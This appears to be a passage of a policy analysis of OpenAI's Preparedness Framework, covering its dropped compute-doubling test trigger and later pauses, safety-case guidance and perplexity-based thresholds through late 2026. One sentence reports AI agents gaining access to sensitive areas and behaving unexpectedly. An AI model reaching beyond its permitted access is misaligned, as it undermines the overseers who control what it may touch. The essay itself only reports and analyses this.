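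The record is least complete for o3. OpenAI was developing the model while the Preparedness Framework (Beta) was still in force, so any doubling of effective compute during that time should have triggered tests. But OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first it issued under version 2, which did not require tests at each doubling.

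## How the 2025 revision left the trigger out, and what followed

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not contain the term "effective compute" in its 21 pages. OpenAI ended its promise to test at every doubling by leaving it out of this version.

An appendix lists twelve "key changes" from the Beta, and the removal of the trigger is not among them. OpenAI did not claim the list was complete, but it did include other things it had dropped or scaled back. It removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they played no practical part in its work. It also moved persuasion out of the framework, gave safety drills a lower priority, and stopped re-running capability tests on models with safeguards added, a practice it now considered flawed. The sixth item, on how OpenAI tries to measure a model's full abilities, was the obvious place to report a change in the schedule,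 but it describes two types of evaluation without mentioning how often OpenAI would run them. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), doesn't mention the trigger either.

### What decides when OpenAI tests

Version 2 ties testing to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability level, unless OpenAI has already addressed the resulting risks in a Safeguards Report, its written assessment of the protections in place. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for instance because customers can now fine-tune them. They also include agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance the frontier, and significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally. The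 SAG decides doubtful cases.

Before each covered deployment, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with preset scores at which a model may have reached a dangerous level. The SAG receives the results and can decide that the model has crossed the level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

The rule for models still in development is a single sentence. If a possible severe risk before release is "justified by our forecasts and threat models", OpenAI will "select an appropriate checkpoint during development" and apply the framework to it. OpenAI decides whether a checkpoint needs testing and which one to test, and testing a single checkpoint would satisfy the rule. OpenAI also wrote in the introduction that it evaluates models "before we deploy our models and during development", but it gave no schedule.

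Version 2 still has rules that depend on knowing a model's level during training. OpenAI must have suitable security controls in place while developing a model at the high level. At the critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Beta limited how far effective compute could grow between checks, whereas version 2 relies on forecasts. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will stay below the critical level, the framework may not require a test that could prove the forecast wrong until just before release.

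The table compares version 2 with the doubling trigger alone, leaving aside the Beta's general duty to test "as often as needed".

| Event | Doubling trigger | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A training run ends at 10 times the effective compute of the last model tested | Three rounds during the run | A round before release, and a checkpoint test if forecasts justify one |
| Further training makes a model much more capable but raises effective compute by only 10 percent | No test | A round before release |
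| OpenAI lets customers fine-tune an existing model | No test | A new assessment, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply |
| OpenAI builds a powerful agent for internal use only | A test only if effective compute has more than doubled | A round before deployment, if the agent substantially advances the frontier |

### The case for dropping the trigger

OpenAI did not defend the removal in either document, but its remarks about reasoning models suggest the best defence. It wrote that better models were arriving more often because advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". It added in the announcement that improvements sometimes came "without major new training runs".

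Suppose a model took 100 units of compute to pre-train, and OpenAI then uses 10 more to teach it to reason, with no change in efficiency. Effective compute rises by 10 percent, even if the model becomes far better at finding security flaws. Five successive upgrades of that size would raise it by about 60 percent, still short of a doubling. OpenAI would have to test for these gains under a rule that requires tests before each significant release, but not under the doubling trigger.

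OpenAI, however, gave its observation as a reason for automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases. OpenAI says it ran such tests throughout GPT-4.5's training. It could have kept the doubling trigger for large training runs and added the new rule for releases. Reasoning models are a good reason to add a second trigger, but they do much less to justify removing the first.

Covering internal agents is an improvement. Under version 2, OpenAI has to assess a significant new agent even if no customer will ever use it. This is close to the minimum METR proposed, which was testing before widespread use inside the company. But the requirement applies only if the agent represents a "substantial increase in the capability frontier", and OpenAI judges whether it does.

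The main loss was a numerical threshold that staff could check. An employee with access to the training logs could have shown that effective compute had more than doubled since the last test, though outsiders never had the records to do so. Version 2 invites any employee to report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate, but an employee who thinks OpenAI should have tested a checkpoint must now argue that the company's forecast was unreasonable. The SAG advises on such questions, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the SAG.

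### What the critics noticed

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman found version 2's structure more sensible than the Beta's and approved of its wide testing scope, including the internal agents. But version 2 had no safety buffer, and it "hardly mentions forecasting capabilities", which he thought the Beta had handled better. Its scant attention to forecasting is a serious weakness in the rule for checkpoints, since forecasts determine whether that rule applies.

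He also objected to the emphasis on testing before release and again said he would prefer a safety buffer. The body of his post does not discuss the doubling trigger, but he quoted another promise from the same passage of the Beta, to test versions fine-tuned for misuse, and wrote that OpenAI had ignored it.

Mowshowitz, who had welcomed the trigger in 2023, thought version 2 was a step backwards overall. He warned readers that the list of changes was incomplete, but he did not discuss the missing trigger. He was more concerned about the critical level, and repeated his view that a pause must come before a model reaches it.

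His example was AI self-improvement. One sign of the critical level in version 2 is that a model produces a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks) and keeps up that pace for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that at least three generations, and probably four, would pass before OpenAI knew that a model had met this condition. Version 2 also has an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, but he thought that sign came far too late.

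### Trigger points in the EU's code

Testing at intervals returned through regulation. Measure 1.2 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for lighter tests at trigger points, which developers may define by training compute. OpenAI could have used its old doubling trigger to set these points.

OpenAI chose triggers other than compute. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company meets the code and a Californian law, says OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests at appropriate trigger points. These "may include" the release of an updated model, or a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. The code lets developers choose their own triggers, so OpenAI was free to leave out compute. Its wording is still weak. Routine tests are most useful when nobody suspects a problem, but the second trigger applies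 only once someone suspects that a model has become riskier.

OpenAI did accept one fixed interval. Every six months it will decide whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models. It need not update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month. These reviews don't require new tests.

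The governance framework covers models whose legal definitions depend on compute thresholds. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on such thresholds. When it published the governance framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The governance framework therefore added legal duties to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework without replacing it.

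### The pause of August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence came from tests over the previous few days and from expert assessments.

OpenAI tested Astra while still training it, even though no compute trigger required it to, which counts in favour of version 2. But Astra might already have crossed the critical level by the time OpenAI gave the warning, and a safety buffer is meant to prevent that.

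Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company trained and tested at a smaller scale. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the findings about Astra and a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It said Astra had played no part in the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

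OpenAI was stricter with the largest run than the doubling trigger required in one respect. It held back the run until it had more evidence from smaller runs, whereas the Beta did not say whether training would stop while OpenAI tested a checkpoint. But this was an ad hoc decision, and no published rule obliges OpenAI to do the same before the next large run.

The pause was narrower than the halt in version 2, because some work on Astra continued under tighter security. At that point OpenAI had said only that the model might be at the critical level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, where it still linked to the April 2025 announcement as its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it apparently did not do so.

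Press reports such as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described an overhaul already in progress, while OpenAI said that it "will evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. The company set no date and did not say whether the new text would include a timetable for tests.

### Safety documentation before training continues

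OpenAI came closer to a rule about training on September 28, when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called that standard aspirational.

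*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the financial journalist 卜, reports that the requirement applies to starting a run as well as continuing one. A colleague from outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. OpenAI should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem might invalidate the case. The article also reports that the company was already putting these recommendations into practice.

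These guidelines cover a gap in the doubling trigger, because each frontier reinforcement learning run would need approval however much compute it used. But they barely address the large pre-training runs for which the trigger worked best. It is also unclear how often a run must stop for a new review. If one approval lasts until someone finds a problem, a long run could change a model a great deal before the next review. A set compute interval between reviews could settle that, but neither OpenAI's statement of the requirement nor 卜's account includes one.

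*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported on 29 September that OpenAI had again paused training its latest models after more reports of AI agents gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

OpenAI said in September that it was working on a framework to codify its new practices. No successor to version 2 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to deployment. Its headings place containment under research and alignment testing under internal deployment.

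### A return to measuring training

The closest thing to a new compute-based trigger is a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers infer effective compute from a model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, so he was proposing to use the underlying measurement directly.

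That would avoid one of the old trigger's problems. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-4's log-perplexity at about 0.91 and said that a model at about 0.76 had begun producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. To convert that fall into doublings, a developer needs the loss curve's constants *L*₀ and *b*. Take *b* = 0.05 purely as an illustration:

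- If *L*₀ is zero, effective compute rose by a factor of (0.91 / 0.76)²⁰, or about 37, which is roughly five doublings.
- If *L*₀ is 0.4, it rose by a factor of (0.51 / 0.36)²⁰, or about 1,060, which is roughly ten doublings.

The same two measurements could thus require five or ten rounds of tests, depending on an assumption about the curve. A rule requiring tests at losses of 0.80 and 0.75 would avoid that assumption, provided everyone measured loss on the same text.

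Perplexity still misses much of what happens after pre-training. OpenAI acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce perplexity, overfeed.news reported. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much this matters for reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores on a broad capabilities index rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of such models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for OpenAI's models, which Ivanov considered far from certain, a trigger based on perplexity alone would miss a large share of their progress. This is the strongest quantitative evidence for testing at releases as well as during training.

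Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate to be one of several measures. He quoted the commenter Tenobrus, who doubted that it was exactly the right measure for pacing AI development but preferred it to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using compute more efficiently. Effective compute also accounts for these efficiency gains.

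OpenAI took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and using perplexity to help show when a model reaches one. The first threshold would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI specified neither the cutoff nor the evidence a developer would need to pass. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". The proposal does at least tie safety checks to progress in training again, but nobody can say when the first check would be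 due until OpenAI specifies the cutoff.
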